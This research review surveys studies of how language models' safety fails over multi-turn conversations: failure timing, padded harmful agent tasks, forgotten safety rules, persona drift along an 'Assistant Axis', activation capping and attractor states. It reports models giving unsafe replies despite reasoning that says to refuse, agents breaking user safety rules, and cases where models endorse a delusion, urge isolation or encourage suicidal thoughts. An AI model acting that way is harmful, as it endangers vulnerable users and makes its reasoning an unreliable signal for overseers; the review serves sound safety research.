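Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Support Crosses the Line*, tested nine models on 1,058 Chinese-language mental-health scenarios of up to 15 turns each. A reply failed if it broke a professional rule for counsellors, for instance by telling the user to end a relationship instead of leaving the decision to them. Not every such breach counts as a safety failure in this report. GPT-5.5 failed at turn 1 in 7% of scenarios, while ChatCounselor, a model specialised for mental-health support, failed at turn 1 in 67%.

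For the seven open models together, the published counts imply a hazard of 32% at turn 1, 14% at turn 2 and an average of about 5% per turn after that. Pooling a weak model like ChatCounselor with stronger ones would produce some of this decline. But within each of the nine models, failures after turn 1 also came earlier than they would have under constant risk, at turn 4.4 to 6.1 on average instead of 6.6 to 8.2. The scenarios differed in difficulty, so this may have happened because the harder ones tended to fail early, leaving the easier ones for later turns.

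The failure rate depended heavily on how the simulated user behaved. In the main test, a search program steered the user towards messages likely to cause a failure, and Qwen3-32B later failed in 44% of the conversations that had begun acceptably. When the program picked the user's approach at random, the rate was 13%. Wang and colleagues say their results don't show that a longer dialogue causes worse behaviour.

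Among the 2,221 failing conversations that lasted at least three turns, the most common path was a jump from refusal or partial refusal straight to full compliance, although a substantial number went through partial compliance first. The other 58% of the open models' failures came at turn 1 or 2, which left little time for a gradual shift toward compliance.

*The Slow Drift of Support* shows even more clearly how much the user controls when a model fails. Three models talked with the same 50 simulated patients for up to 20 turns. In one version, the patient followed a fixed plan that started with everyday troubles and moved on to harder requests, while in the other, the patient reacted to the model's last reply. The models failed about equally often with the fixed plan (87.3% of conversations) and the reactive patient (88%), but the average failure came at turn 9.21 with the fixed plan and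 turn 4.64 with the reactive patient.

If the risk of failure were constant, failure rates this high would give an average failure time of about 7.3. Failures under the fixed plan came later than that, so the risk must have been rising, while the reactive patient's failures came earlier, which points to a falling risk. The models and patients were the same in both versions. A reader could conclude from the fixed-plan results alone that safeguards wear down over a conversation, or from the reactive-patient results alone that they either fail early or hold.

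*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a small pilot with four failures in 15 conversations. The failures tended to come early, but four are too few to generalise from.

### What safety training did to the survival curves

*SaFeR-Steer* compares survival curves before and after safety training for two small open models that accept images and text. After training, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of conversations that get through eight turns without a failure rose from 6% to 68% for the smaller model and from 13% to 71% for the larger one.

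In these figures, an unexplained "no" also counts as a failure. With a cutoff that counts only harmful replies, the share of conversations that would get through ten turns still rose from 9% to 80%. So most of the improvement comes from fewer harmful replies, not politer refusals.

*SaFeR-Steer* describes the result as a shift of failures to later turns, but any general reduction in risk would also delay them. The smaller model's survival figures correspond to a constant risk of about 30% per turn before training and 5% after. In a ten-turn test, that reduction alone would move the average failure from turn 3.0 to turn 5.1. The higher survival curve therefore shows that the trained model is safer, but not that it is better at staying safe as a conversation grows. The curve's shape also depends on the script, because risky requests can enter at any turn after a harmless opening and later requests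 tend to be harder.

After training, the smaller model still gave an unsafe reply at some point in 32% of conversations, but it failed at the final turn in under 3%. If both counts use the same criterion, nearly all the conversations with an unsafe reply ended with a safe one. That pattern looks much more like the recoveries in the medical test than a permanent loss of safeguards.

Before training, 13% of the smaller model's conversations met the study's overall safety standard. Training on example replies to single messages raised this to 22%, while training on whole conversations raised it to 42%. A further training stage, in which another model adapted its requests to the trained model's replies, raised it to 56%.

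These results suggest that models may also fail early because they have learned to refuse mainly in reply to isolated messages, and so do worse as soon as there is any conversation. *SafeMT* (2025), another test of models that accept images, is consistent with this explanation. For ten models, harmful replies rose most between a single message and a two-turn dialogue.

Beyond two turns, the pattern is less regular. When *SaFeR-Steer* ran its smaller model on that test, the untrained version's rate of harmful replies was 26% for two-turn dialogues, 42% for four turns, 38% for six and 34% for eight. The trained version's rates were much lower but rose with length, from 6% at two turns to 21% at eight.

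### Models that repeat an unsafe reply

Kasu, Lukas and Poppi (2026), in *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better*, describe failures that do not reverse. They ran 450 conversations of 15 turns with three small open models that write out their reasoning before replying. Another model pressed these models for dangerous information throughout. A panel of three language models graded the reasoning and the reply separately at every turn.

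In these tests, a model could settle on an unsafe reply early in the conversation and repeat it until the end. Its written reasoning sometimes stayed safe while this happened. In one set of conversations with Qwen-4B-Thinking, 13.8% of turns had safe reasoning but an unsafe reply, and the reasoning often included a statement that the model should refuse. Across all three models, the panel graded the reasoning safe for 481 of the 1,664 unsafe replies (29%).

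In those cases, the model had probably not lost track of the rule, so context dilution is a poor explanation. A better one is that the model was copying its own earlier reply, as the evidence account would predict. This explanation is far from settled. The graders were small models that saw each piece of text without the rest of the conversation, so some of the mismatches may be grading errors. The reverse mismatch, unsafe reasoning followed by a safe reply, was even more common, at 36% of all turns, so the written reasoning was an unreliable guide to what produced the replies.

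Kasu and colleagues don't count the conversations that became stuck or give the turn at which each did, so it is unclear how often this happens early. Under one of the system prompts, Qwen-4B-Thinking was safest at the start and gave more unsafe replies as the conversations went on. Safety could have eroded slowly within each conversation, or single conversations could have become stuck suddenly at different turns, which would produce the same gradual rise in the average.

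### Agents facing the same choice 20 times

Failure in the marshmallow test by Bogdanov and colleagues means ending the task early, which is harmless, but the test is a useful comparison because agents face the same choice at every step. Even so, more than a third of the 17.6% of agents that gave in did so at the first step.

The agents differed from the outset, so early failures could occur without any change in the request, because the more susceptible agents gave in first. The odds of giving in at any given step were 8.7 times as high for agents told to play a child as for those told to play an adult. For agents told to play an elderly person, the odds were 5.6 times as high as for those playing an adult.

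Only Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral Small had a second wave of failures late in the task. A five-step test would have missed it.

### Model, requests or test length

In *TAF-MED*, 87% of the failures after the first turn came at the first of the two follow-ups. If the risk had been the same at both, the share would have been 62%, so the test's short length doesn't explain the pattern. A three-turn test does make failures look earlier than they are, because it can't record one at turn 10.

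Differences between models do much more to explain how many conversations fail than when they fail. At turn 3 of the medical test, the hazard ranged from 4% for Grok 4.3 to 66% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but all eight models failed most often at the first follow-up.

What the user asks seems to matter most. In the medical test, the unsafe rate at turn 2 varied by 58 percentage points between kinds of question, while the overall rate changed by only 10 points from turn 2 to turn 3. In the mental-health dialogues, a different style of user turned a rising hazard into a falling one. If the user in a test requests something dangerous straight away, most failures will occur early, and in most of the remaining conversations the model will keep replying safely.

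None of these conversations went beyond 20 turns, so slow erosion could still occur in longer ones. In most of these tests, as in the tests of yielding, pressure also increased as the conversation got longer. To detect erosion, an experimenter would have to make the same request for the first time at turn 2 in some conversations and at turn 50 in others, with only harmless talk beforehand.

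## Experiments that add length or repeat instructions

Several experiments come close to that design. Some put harmless text between an instruction and the request that tests it, and others restate the instruction late in the conversation. Both test context dilution more directly than measuring the failure turn does, because the experimenter controls how much text separates the instruction from the reply.

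### Drift within eight rounds

The best-known early test is the eight-round experiment that Li and colleagues ran in 2024. Two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talked to each other, each with its own system prompt from a set of 100. To test round 5, for example, the team replaced the user's fifth message in the stored conversation with a test question and scored the new reply. The test therefore didn't affect the conversation, and harder questions can't explain why scores fell over the rounds.

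The chatbot also began to follow its partner's system prompt, which it had never seen. Dilution can't explain this, although it can explain why a chatbot stops following its own instruction. Evidence accumulation looks like a better explanation, with the partner's messages serving as examples of how to write.

Li and colleagues suspected that fading attention was the cause. However, their attention data came from 12 conversations with a smaller model, and they described the match between the two declines as "co-occurrence". They tested the idea with a method called split-softmax, which raises the system prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and reduces the other shares accordingly. With k = 0.5, a share of 25% becomes 50%, and a share of 4% becomes 20%. The method adds no text to the context, so any benefit can't come from a new instruction.

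With this boost, the chatbot followed its system prompt better but was less accurate on a general knowledge test. When the two methods reduced accuracy by similar amounts, split-softmax did better than repeating the system prompt in early rounds and worse in later ones. The boosted share still shrinks as the conversation grows, which may be why repetition overtook it. But the early advantage came before much text had built up, so the boost probably strengthens instructions in general as well as offsetting a decline. The experiment had no control that boosted a different passage. Xiang later added one and also concluded that dilution was the cause, but the test on an actual instruction was too small to be conclusive.

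### Rules that models can state but do not follow

Newer models keep to simple instructions much better. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven models a standing instruction, such as to answer in exactly three bullet points, and then asked related questions without repeating it. On average, the models satisfied both the instruction and the current request in 90.9% of tests at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell the most, from 64% to 54%, but with about 25 tests at each point, the difference is only two or three replies.

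A follow-up with the other six models went up to 50 turns. The models failed 4 of 72 tests at turn 12, 3 of 72 at turn 30 and 7 of 72 at turn 50, so if they lose their instructions as text accumulates, they do so slowly.

Zhu and Yuan also examined all 79 failures from the main test. They went back to the point of each failure and asked the model to state the rule, which it could do in 70 cases. This doesn't exclude dilution as a cause, because a rule could lose its influence over ordinary replies long before the model became unable to state it. A question about the rule directs the model's attention to it, whereas a request to explain the pros and cons of something does not.

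Other details do count against dilution. At turn 50, all five failures on numerical rules involved counting something within the reply itself, which is a matter of skill. When the rule was restated, the model fully corrected 49 of the 79 failures. In the other 30, it still failed at least partly, even though it had just been given the rule again.

### Padding a harmful request

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether length alone weakens refusals. They used AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents with simulated tools. One task is to make a fake video of two politicians and post it as real. In the main experiment, they inserted random tokens between the task and the agent's first reply.

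Padding affected the models' refusal rates differently. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens of it. Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% without padding. At 200,000 tokens, its rate fell by half according to the results section, but to about 10% according to the abstract. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate up to 150,000 tokens, the most it could handle. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often at first, then more often as the padding approached its input limit.

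Refusals did not fall in every model, which suggests that added text does not simply weaken safety. Padding can dilute the request, though not the safety training. When the request is harder to identify, a model might refuse less because it fails to detect the harm, or more because it can't determine what the user wants. Dilution could therefore fit either result, but it would not have predicted which models would refuse less and which would refuse more.

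Much of the change may have had little to do with safety. Grok's success on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens. It had stopped completing tasks of any kind, so its lower refusal rate did not mean that it was doing more harm. GPT-4.1-nano's success on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% as its refusals rose, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of those refusals. GPT-4.1-nano also judged refusals for three of the four models, including itself, and the hosting companies' filters may have affected the results.

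Grok's refusals also came later within a task as padding increased, with a larger proportion occurring after the agent had used at least one tool. Counting refusals doesn't distinguish these from immediate ones, although the agent may already have gathered information for the harmful task.

The position and content of the padding also mattered. Performance on harmful tasks declined more slowly when the padding came before the task instead of after it. The total length was the same, so the difference came from the distance between the task and the reply. That distance would have no effect if attention were spread evenly. For GPT-4.1-nano, ordinary prose did less damage than random tokens, and a list of other tasks did the most. This fits the earlier finding that rival statements do more damage than neutral text.

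Newer models also react to content more than to length. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave models either part of a real coding session or meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure, then asked questions such as which programming language they liked best. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual assistant manner, which includes denying any preferences. After the real session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than after the filler. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had a similar effect.

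In a larger set of 57 sessions, some over 2,000 turns long, the shift was already present a tenth of the way through and then shrank slightly, whereas dilution would have made it grow. When Ding and colleagues added newer models in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.2 points and GPT-6 hardly at all. But these sizes depend heavily on the judge. Across five judges, the average shift for the main model in the larger set was only about 1% of the scale. Having a favourite programming language is also not a safety failure.

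### Reminders slow drift but do not stop it

Dongre and colleagues tested reminders on models playing customers in simulated airline and shop conversations. Reminders of the customer's goal lowered the average distance from the reference model by 6% to 12%. A judge's rating of how well the replies fitted the goal rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5.

Their evidence that reminders lower a stable level of drift is weaker. Random error alone can make b, the slope in their drift equation, negative. If the distances varied purely at random around a fixed average, b would be −1. For the two Llama models without reminders, b was about −1.0 and −1.4.

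With reminders, b for Llama-3.1-8B was −2.4. Taken literally, this means that if the distance started 1 point above the settling point, it would next be 1.4 points below it, then 2 points above it, in ever larger swings. The distance would never settle, so the lower level of 17.6 has no clear meaning. For Llama-3.1-70B, the estimated level rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7.

Leins and colleagues compared the effects of a reminder's content and timing. They ran 1,200 conversations of 14 turns in which a model played a student with ADHD talking to a friend about school. Every two turns, four models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

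| Message to the model | Reduction in the rate of decline | Average final rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 |
| Two sentences pointing back to the system prompt | 22–27% | 10.6–10.9 |
| The whole persona description again | 35–38% | 12.9–13.2 |
| New advice on which symptoms to show more or less | 87% | 18.9 |

The advice worked much better than repeating the description in full. This suggests that the description's loss of influence was not the only problem, and that the models also needed help applying it to the conversation. But another model wrote the advice from the same questionnaire that measured the outcome, so part of the advice's advantage may come from steering the models toward what the questionnaire measured. Symptoms might also fade simply because a student who has already talked about losing homework has less reason to bring it up again.

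Sending messages only after the rating had drifted past a threshold worked no better overall than sending them on a fixed schedule, even though it usually led to more messages. By the time the system detected drift, some of the damage had already happened.

Each reminder stayed in the context for one reply before the software removed it. Ratings fell by about 5 points between checks with no reminder and changed by less than 1 point between checks with a reminder. The 5-point drop includes the steep initial decline, before any reminders, so it overstates how much ratings fell once a reminder was removed. Still, the improved replies stayed in the context after the reminder was gone, and they did not keep the model in character for long. This is evidence against the idea that a model's earlier replies largely determine how it behaves next.

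*A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, a small study by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, is closer to the safety failures that matter most. They ran 12-turn conversations in which unsupported beliefs could build up, using nine simulated users. Each user talked to a model that received regular grounding prompts, one that received a single safety framing, and one that received neither. Two models scored how far each conversation confirmed the user's beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4. Regular grounding lowered the score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention.

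The single framing scored almost the same as the repeated one, with a difference of 0.03 points (95% confidence interval about ±0.2). If dilution were at work, a one-time instruction should become less effective than a repeated one, but twelve turns may be too few for that to happen, and one score for a whole conversation can't show whether the last few replies differed. The judges may also have been able to guess which version they were reading, because a simple classifier identified it from the replies 56% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

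### A safety rule left behind

The clearest evidence for an effect of length comes from Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*. They wrote 103 tasks in which a user gives an agent a job and a safety rule, such as backing up a file before deleting it, and later asks the agent to resume the job. In some versions the user repeats the rule when asking the agent to resume, and in others the agent has to find it in the earlier conversation. The long versions add about 6,000 tokens of harmless chat before the request to resume, spread over 28 to 80 turns, on subjects such as Kyoto's writers and Bauhaus architecture.

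The table shows how often each agent finished the job but broke the rule.

| Model | Short, rule repeated | Short, not repeated | Long, rule repeated | Long, not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% |
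| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 4.9% | 17.5% | 25.0% |

For GPT-5.5, neither the chat nor the missing reminder raised the failure rate alone, but together they raised it twelvefold. Most of the other models show the same pattern. Llama-3.1-8B is a partial exception because it often broke the rule in long conversations even when the user had just repeated it, and without a reminder it failed to carry out about half of the long tasks.

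Nobody in these conversations pressed the agent to break the rule, so sycophancy is an unlikely cause. The chat contained no earlier violations to serve as precedents. Repeated chances to fail don't fit as an explanation either, because the agent had the same job to resume in all four versions.

Shen and colleagues also prove that an agent will almost certainly break a rule eventually if its risk at each opportunity never drops below some fixed level. This holds whether or not length raises the risk. The experiment shows how much length could matter. If GPT-5.5 resumed ten such jobs, each with the same independent risk, its chance of breaking at least one rule would be 10% at a risk of 1% per job and 73% at a risk of 12.4%.

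### Does a reminder undo dilution?

A reminder adds a new instruction, so it may work even if the original one never lost influence. It also interrupts the conversation, and the interruption alone could return a model to its usual behavior.

Ding and colleagues inserted a short exchange that reminded the model it was an AI without preferences and showed it how to give a bare one-line answer. Nearly all models then scored close to the maximum for assistant-like answers, including models that had hardly drifted, so the exchange did more than restore what they had lost. It also raised compliance with four other output formats by 8 percentage points, but a placebo exchange with the same structure and no mention of the model's persona raised compliance just as much.

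Rerunning the pharmacy conversation with changes could distinguish between these explanations. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the share of reruns in which the assistant approves the double dose at turn 20.

| Change | The rule was diluted | A reminder works as a new instruction | Any interruption helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the rule at turn 19 | Fewer failures | Fewer failures | Fewer failures |
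| Insert a notice about opening hours at turn 19 | No change | No change | Fewer failures |
| Cut the soup and the night shifts but keep the complaints | Fewer failures | No change | No change |
| Increase attention to the original rule without adding text | Fewer failures | No change | No change |

All three explanations predict that repeating the rule will help, so most reminder experiments can't distinguish between them. The last change is possible only with open models, and it needs a matching boost to some other passage as a control. Limiting the model's activations also changes its behaviour without adding text, but it tests for persona drift instead.

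The GHOST experiment includes versions of the first three changes. Repeating the rule lowered GPT-5.5's failure rate to 1%, and so did leaving out the chat, which adds no new instruction. In a separate test with Qwen3.5-4B, a general reminder to follow any earlier requirements that still applied lowered failures only from 31% to 28%. Automatically adding the specific rule to the new request lowered them to 4%. Therefore, neither an interruption nor a general reminder explains the benefit.

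However, leaving out the chat removes a change of subject as well as 6,000 tokens. After a long talk about Kyoto, an agent might treat the user's new request as complete in itself and assume the old conditions no longer apply. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not identify a forgetting mechanism. They also tested only two lengths, so their results do not show whether the risk rises steeply at first and then levels off, as the dilution formula predicts, or jumps as soon as the subject changes.

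## Measuring persona drift inside the model

Persona drift is hard to judge from a transcript, because a warm or playful reply may still come from the trained Assistant character. Lu and colleagues therefore measured drift in the model's activations. Their method places each reply on a scale between the default Assistant and other characters, so researchers can track drift in the turns before a failure.

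### Building the Assistant Axis

The team built a separate scale for each of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

1. With help from Claude, they listed 275 roles, such as editor, consultant, ghost and leviathan. They also prepared five system prompts for each role and 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work.
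2. The model answered every question under every prompt, giving 1,200 replies per role. A second model judged whether each reply played the role fully, partly or not at all, and the team discarded roles with too few successful replies.
3. For each role, they averaged the activations in a middle layer over all the tokens in the replies, which gave one long list of numbers.
4. They made a similar list for the default Assistant, using the same questions with either no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".
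5. They subtracted the average of the fully played roles from the default Assistant's list. The result is the direction they call the Assistant Axis.

To find a reply's position, they multiply its average activations by the axis, number by number, and add up the products. A higher total means the model is closer to its default Assistant persona.

A separate analysis makes it unlikely that the axis is an accident of the chosen roles. The direction along which the roles differed most was almost the same in all three models, with the default Assistant close to one end. Steering showed that the direction also affects behaviour. When asked its name while playing a debugger, Qwen normally said it was Qwen. With its activations pushed away from the Assistant end, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

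The axis captures only part of the model's internal state. In ordinary chats, all the persona directions together accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. A position on one axis also can't show whether the model still represents a particular claim as false. The axis varies between languages too. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compared axes on a similarity measure where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The Chinese and English axes scored 0.62, while the axes for languages other than Chinese averaged 0.79 with one another. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis but treats it only as a measuring scale, not as the Assistant's one true direction.

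### Drift depends on the subject

To track positions over a conversation, Lu and colleagues had language models play human users in four settings: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk and philosophical talk about AI. Each setting had five invented users with 20 topics each, for a total of 100 conversations per setting, and each conversation ran for up to 15 turns. One therapy user was a graduate student who felt paralysed by minor feedback from an adviser. The team repeated the experiment with three different models playing the users.

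During coding and writing, the tested models mostly stayed within the Assistant's usual range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they drifted much further from it, whichever model played the user. Gemma also drifted somewhat during writing, probably because users asked for particular literary voices, and Llama drifted more in philosophy than in therapy.

The tested models had no system prompt, so they had no standing instructions at the start of the conversation that could lose influence later. That form of context dilution therefore can't explain this drift.

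Anthropic's *assistant axis*, a summary of the research for general readers, says the models drift "steadily" in these conversations. The published curves can't establish that because they show averages, which could hide sudden shifts. Each point also includes only the conversations that lasted that long. When the team measured positions along the main direction of difference between roles instead of the Assistant Axis, some therapy and philosophy conversations were already low at the start. This looks more like a response to the subject than gradual drift. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports both steady movement away from refusal-related representations and abrupt transitions.

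The simulated users may also have caused more drift than real users would, because they were instructed that the purpose was to evoke interesting persona behaviour from the other model. But simulated users in coding conversations received the same instruction, so it doesn't explain why drift differed between conversation subjects.

### What the latest message explains

The most useful result for interpreting timing comes from a regression, a statistical method for predicting one quantity from others. For each tested model, Lu and colleagues converted about 15,000 user messages into lists of numbers representing their meaning. They used these lists to predict the position of the next reply and how far that position had moved since the previous reply. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position (measured by R²) but only about 10% of the variation in the change.

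The latest message explains the model's position well but the change in its position poorly. This counts against a state that builds up slowly from the user's messages. If each message shifted the model slightly and the shifts lasted, the latest message would explain the change well, because the change would be the shift it caused. It would explain the position poorly, because the position would be the sum of all the shifts so far.

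However, other kinds of slow build-up can produce the same numbers. The regression used 15,000 of the 18,000 messages that all the conversations with one model could contain, so it must have pooled the four subjects. A message about a panic attack therefore identifies the conversation as therapy-like, and this alone helps to predict the position.

Suppose that half of all conversations are about coding and stay at position 0. The other half are therapy-like and fall by exactly 1 point per turn for 15 turns, whatever the user writes. Each reply also varies randomly, with a standard deviation of about 1 point. The user's message matters here only because it reveals the subject, but it would still explain 61% of the variation in position and 11% of the variation in the change from one reply to the next.

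The table compares this example with three other invented processes.

| Process | Position explained by latest message | Change explained by latest message |
|---|---|---|
| No memory; consecutive messages unrelated | 65% | 33% |
| No memory; consecutive messages similar | 65% | 10% |
| Every message adds a lasting push, unrelated to the others | 13% | 100% |
| Steady decline in therapy-like talk, none in coding | 61% | 11% |
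| Measured by Lu and colleagues | 53–77% | about 10% |

In the first two rows, the reply depends only on the latest message and chance. The latest message explains much less of the change in position than of the position itself, because the change also depends on the previous message. In the second row, the effects of consecutive messages have a correlation of 0.56, which is plausible for people who stay on one subject. The measurements are incompatible with the third row, but they fit the second row (a process with no memory) and the fourth (a steady decline) equally well.

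Lu and colleagues note that the user's message also depends on the conversation so far, so it may predict the position partly because it reflects earlier turns.

### Separating the message from the history

A better regression would predict the new position from the latest message and the previous position together:

position_t = c + f(message_t) + ρ · position_{t−1} + noise

Here c is a constant, f is the effect of the message, and ρ (rho) is the share of the previous position that carries over. ρ is 0 if the model has no memory beyond the latest message and 1 if pushes last forever. In the invented examples, ρ would be 0 in both rows without memory and about 0.9 for the steady decline, so this regression would distinguish two cases that the published regression can't.

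The estimate of ρ could still be wrong, because the numbers that represent a message capture only part of its meaning. If they leave out something that persists between turns, such as the user's growing distress, the previous position will partly stand in for it, and the estimate will be too high. Random error in the previous position would make the estimate too low. Adding the turn number to the formula would help to distinguish carry-over from a general trend over the conversation.

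An experiment avoids most of these problems if it ends many different histories with the same message, because any difference between the replies must then come from the history or from chance.

*AMEL* (2026) used this design for yes/no judgements. Models judged the same items either with no history or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier turns. In some conditions, 90% of the earlier judgements had gone one way. The study describes its accumulation curve as flat, so the effect of a slanted history did not grow steadily with its length. This is evidence against slow build-up, although the study measured judgements rather than personas.

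Ding and colleagues applied a similar design to persona, and their results complicate the finding that coding causes little drift. They stopped one coding session of 1,242 turns at 12 points and asked the same unrelated questions each time. At every stop, the answers were less typical of an assistant than answers given after filler text, by an average of 0.72 points on the 0-to-3 scale. The gap remained even after the software had replaced older parts of the session with summaries five times.

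The two findings are compatible. Lu and colleagues measured replies to coding questions, which call for an assistant's manner. Ding and colleagues changed the subject and asked about preferences, where the effects of a conversation's history can show more easily. The same question got different answers after different histories, so the latest message can't be the whole explanation. The result is weaker evidence about whether drift grows with conversation length. The contexts were only about 30,000 characters long, a small part of the full session, so later tests may have contained no more text than earlier ones.

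In the pharmacy example, the customer's first and last questions are identical. If the latest message alone determined the model's position, the two replies would have the same position, and persona drift couldn't explain why only the second was unsafe. Her talk about her sick father could have moved the model temporarily, but the soup recipe should have moved it back. Persona drift can explain the failure at turn 20 only if some effect of the earlier conversation remains after a plain practical question.

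### From position to harm

To test whether a model's position is related to harmful behaviour, Lu and colleagues created 2,750 opening turns by combining the 275 roles with ten harmless questions. They followed each opening with each of 440 harmful questions, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. The model's position in the first reply correlated with the rate of harmful second replies at 0.39 to 0.52, depending on the model.

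A correlation of that size means position accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harm. The kind of character also mattered, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant but the demon gave more harmful replies. The model very rarely gave harmful replies when it was near the Assistant end, so the team concludes that moving away from the Assistant makes harmful traits possible but not certain.

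These conversations had only two turns, and an instruction to play a role moved the model away from the Assistant. The role description was still in the context when the model received the harmful question, so it could have caused both the model's position and the harm. In that case, the position would predict the harm without causing it.

The same data could help answer the question the regression left open. The experiment paired every harmful question with every opening, so the final message and the history varied independently. If the researchers also recorded the position of the second reply, they could calculate how much of its variation came from the question and how much from the opening. The harm rates already suggest that the opening matters, because the same 440 questions produced more harm after some openings than after others.

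### Activation capping

To find out whether position itself affects harm, Lu and colleagues stopped the activations from moving too far from the Assistant. They call the method activation capping, and it changes the activations h of each token like this:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The axis is v, the token's position along it is ⟨h, v⟩, and τ (tau) is the lowest position allowed. If the position is above τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 3 and τ is 5, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the position to 5 (assuming v has length 1). The rest of the activations stay the same.

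Capping worked best when the team applied it to several neighbouring layers at once, 8 of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80. They did not report capping results for Gemma. The best settings cut harmful replies by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic puts the reduction at roughly 50%. Even a 60% reduction from the original rates of 65% to 89% would leave 26% to 35% of replies harmful.

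The main score provides little evidence about late failures because it comes from 1,100 prompts that each assign a harmful persona and immediately ask one question. A method that keeps a model from adopting a harmful persona at turn 1 might not keep it from becoming a confidant by turn 15.

Like a reminder, capping may do more than undo drift. The team set τ at about the average position of the default Assistant. If normal replies are spread evenly around that average, about half fall below it, and capping would make those more Assistant-like even when no drift had occurred. A fairer test of whether drift causes the failures would set τ at the model's position at turn 1 of the same conversation. Capping would then only prevent drift, without making the model more cautious than it was at the start.

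### Four conversations

The evidence on longer conversations comes from four case studies, in which a person or a model played a user who might provoke harmful replies. The team then replayed the same user messages with capping.

In one conversation, the user told Qwen at turn 1 to play a broker of inside information, and its position dropped at once. It fell again when the user asked about the character's background and rose when the user asked for practical explanations. After enough of these, the position returned to the Assistant's range. When the user then asked for help with a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns, although it had consistently given unethical information before.

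This recovery is hard to reconcile with a state that can only build up. The instruction to play the broker and the harmful replies were still in the context, and the evidence account would count those replies as precedents. But the later explanations were in the context too, and a run of ordinary helpful answers may have served as precedents for the Assistant persona.

The other three conversations did get worse over time. One user told Qwen that it was becoming conscious and kept objecting to its cautious answers. Qwen's position fell as the objections continued. When the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." Another user told Qwen about a traumatic experience, and Qwen eventually promised to be with the user forever and encouraged them to withdraw from other people. In the third, described earlier, Llama encouraged suicidal thoughts.

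With capping, the models were more measured in all three conversations. Qwen no longer endorsed the delusion, and both models suggested contact with other people. The user's words were the same in both versions, so a change in the user can't explain the improvement. Keeping them the same also makes the replays somewhat artificial, since a real user might have responded differently to the more careful replies.

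Capping from the first turn changes both the model's activations at the end of the conversation and all its earlier replies, so either change could make the final reply safer. To separate the two effects, researchers could keep the uncapped transcript and apply capping only while the model reads it and writes the last reply. If that reply were still harmful, the accumulated text would be the more likely cause. If it became safe, the earlier replies would not be enough to cause the failure without the shift in activations.

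Capping may also prevent the model from yielding to the user. Lu and colleagues describe Qwen's support for the delusion as sycophantic. The user in that conversation both pressed for agreement and asked the model to reflect on its own nature, so persona drift and sycophancy could each explain the failure.

### Attractor states

When two language models talk to each other without a human, their conversations often end up in a state typical of the models, whatever the starting topic. Researchers call these end points attractor states. The best-known example comes from Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4, in which over 90% of conversations between two copies of the model moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to near-wordless symbols.

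Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied this more systematically with 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They compared the replies by meaning, after removing differences due to topic. When each model debated a copy of itself, the replies of different models began close together in meaning and moved apart over the turns, each model's toward a separate region. The distance from each region to its nearest neighbour was greater than the spread of replies within it. The pattern also appeared when the models had no side to argue, and repeated runs ended in similar places.

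When two different models debated, they ended up on average 24% closer together than they did when each talked to itself. Claude Haiku moved about 27% of the way towards its partner's usual end point, while GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67%. Claude Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku does. These measurements are of the replies' text, not the models' activations, so they don't show whether the models moved along the Assistant Axis.

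Attractor states could reconcile persona drift with the regression. *The Claude Bliss Attractor* attributes them to a small bias that grows because each output becomes the next input. The bias could be too slight to notice in a single reply.

A conversation can drift over many replies even if each reply depends only on the message before it, so drift doesn't require memory inside the model. Suppose a score measures how mystical a message is, and a model's reply always scores 0.9 times the score of the latest message, plus 1. If two such models talk to each other, starting from a message that scores 0, their replies score 1, then 1.9, then 2.7. The twentieth reply scores 8.8, and the scores gradually approach 10. Dongre and colleagues used an equation of the same form for drift that settles.

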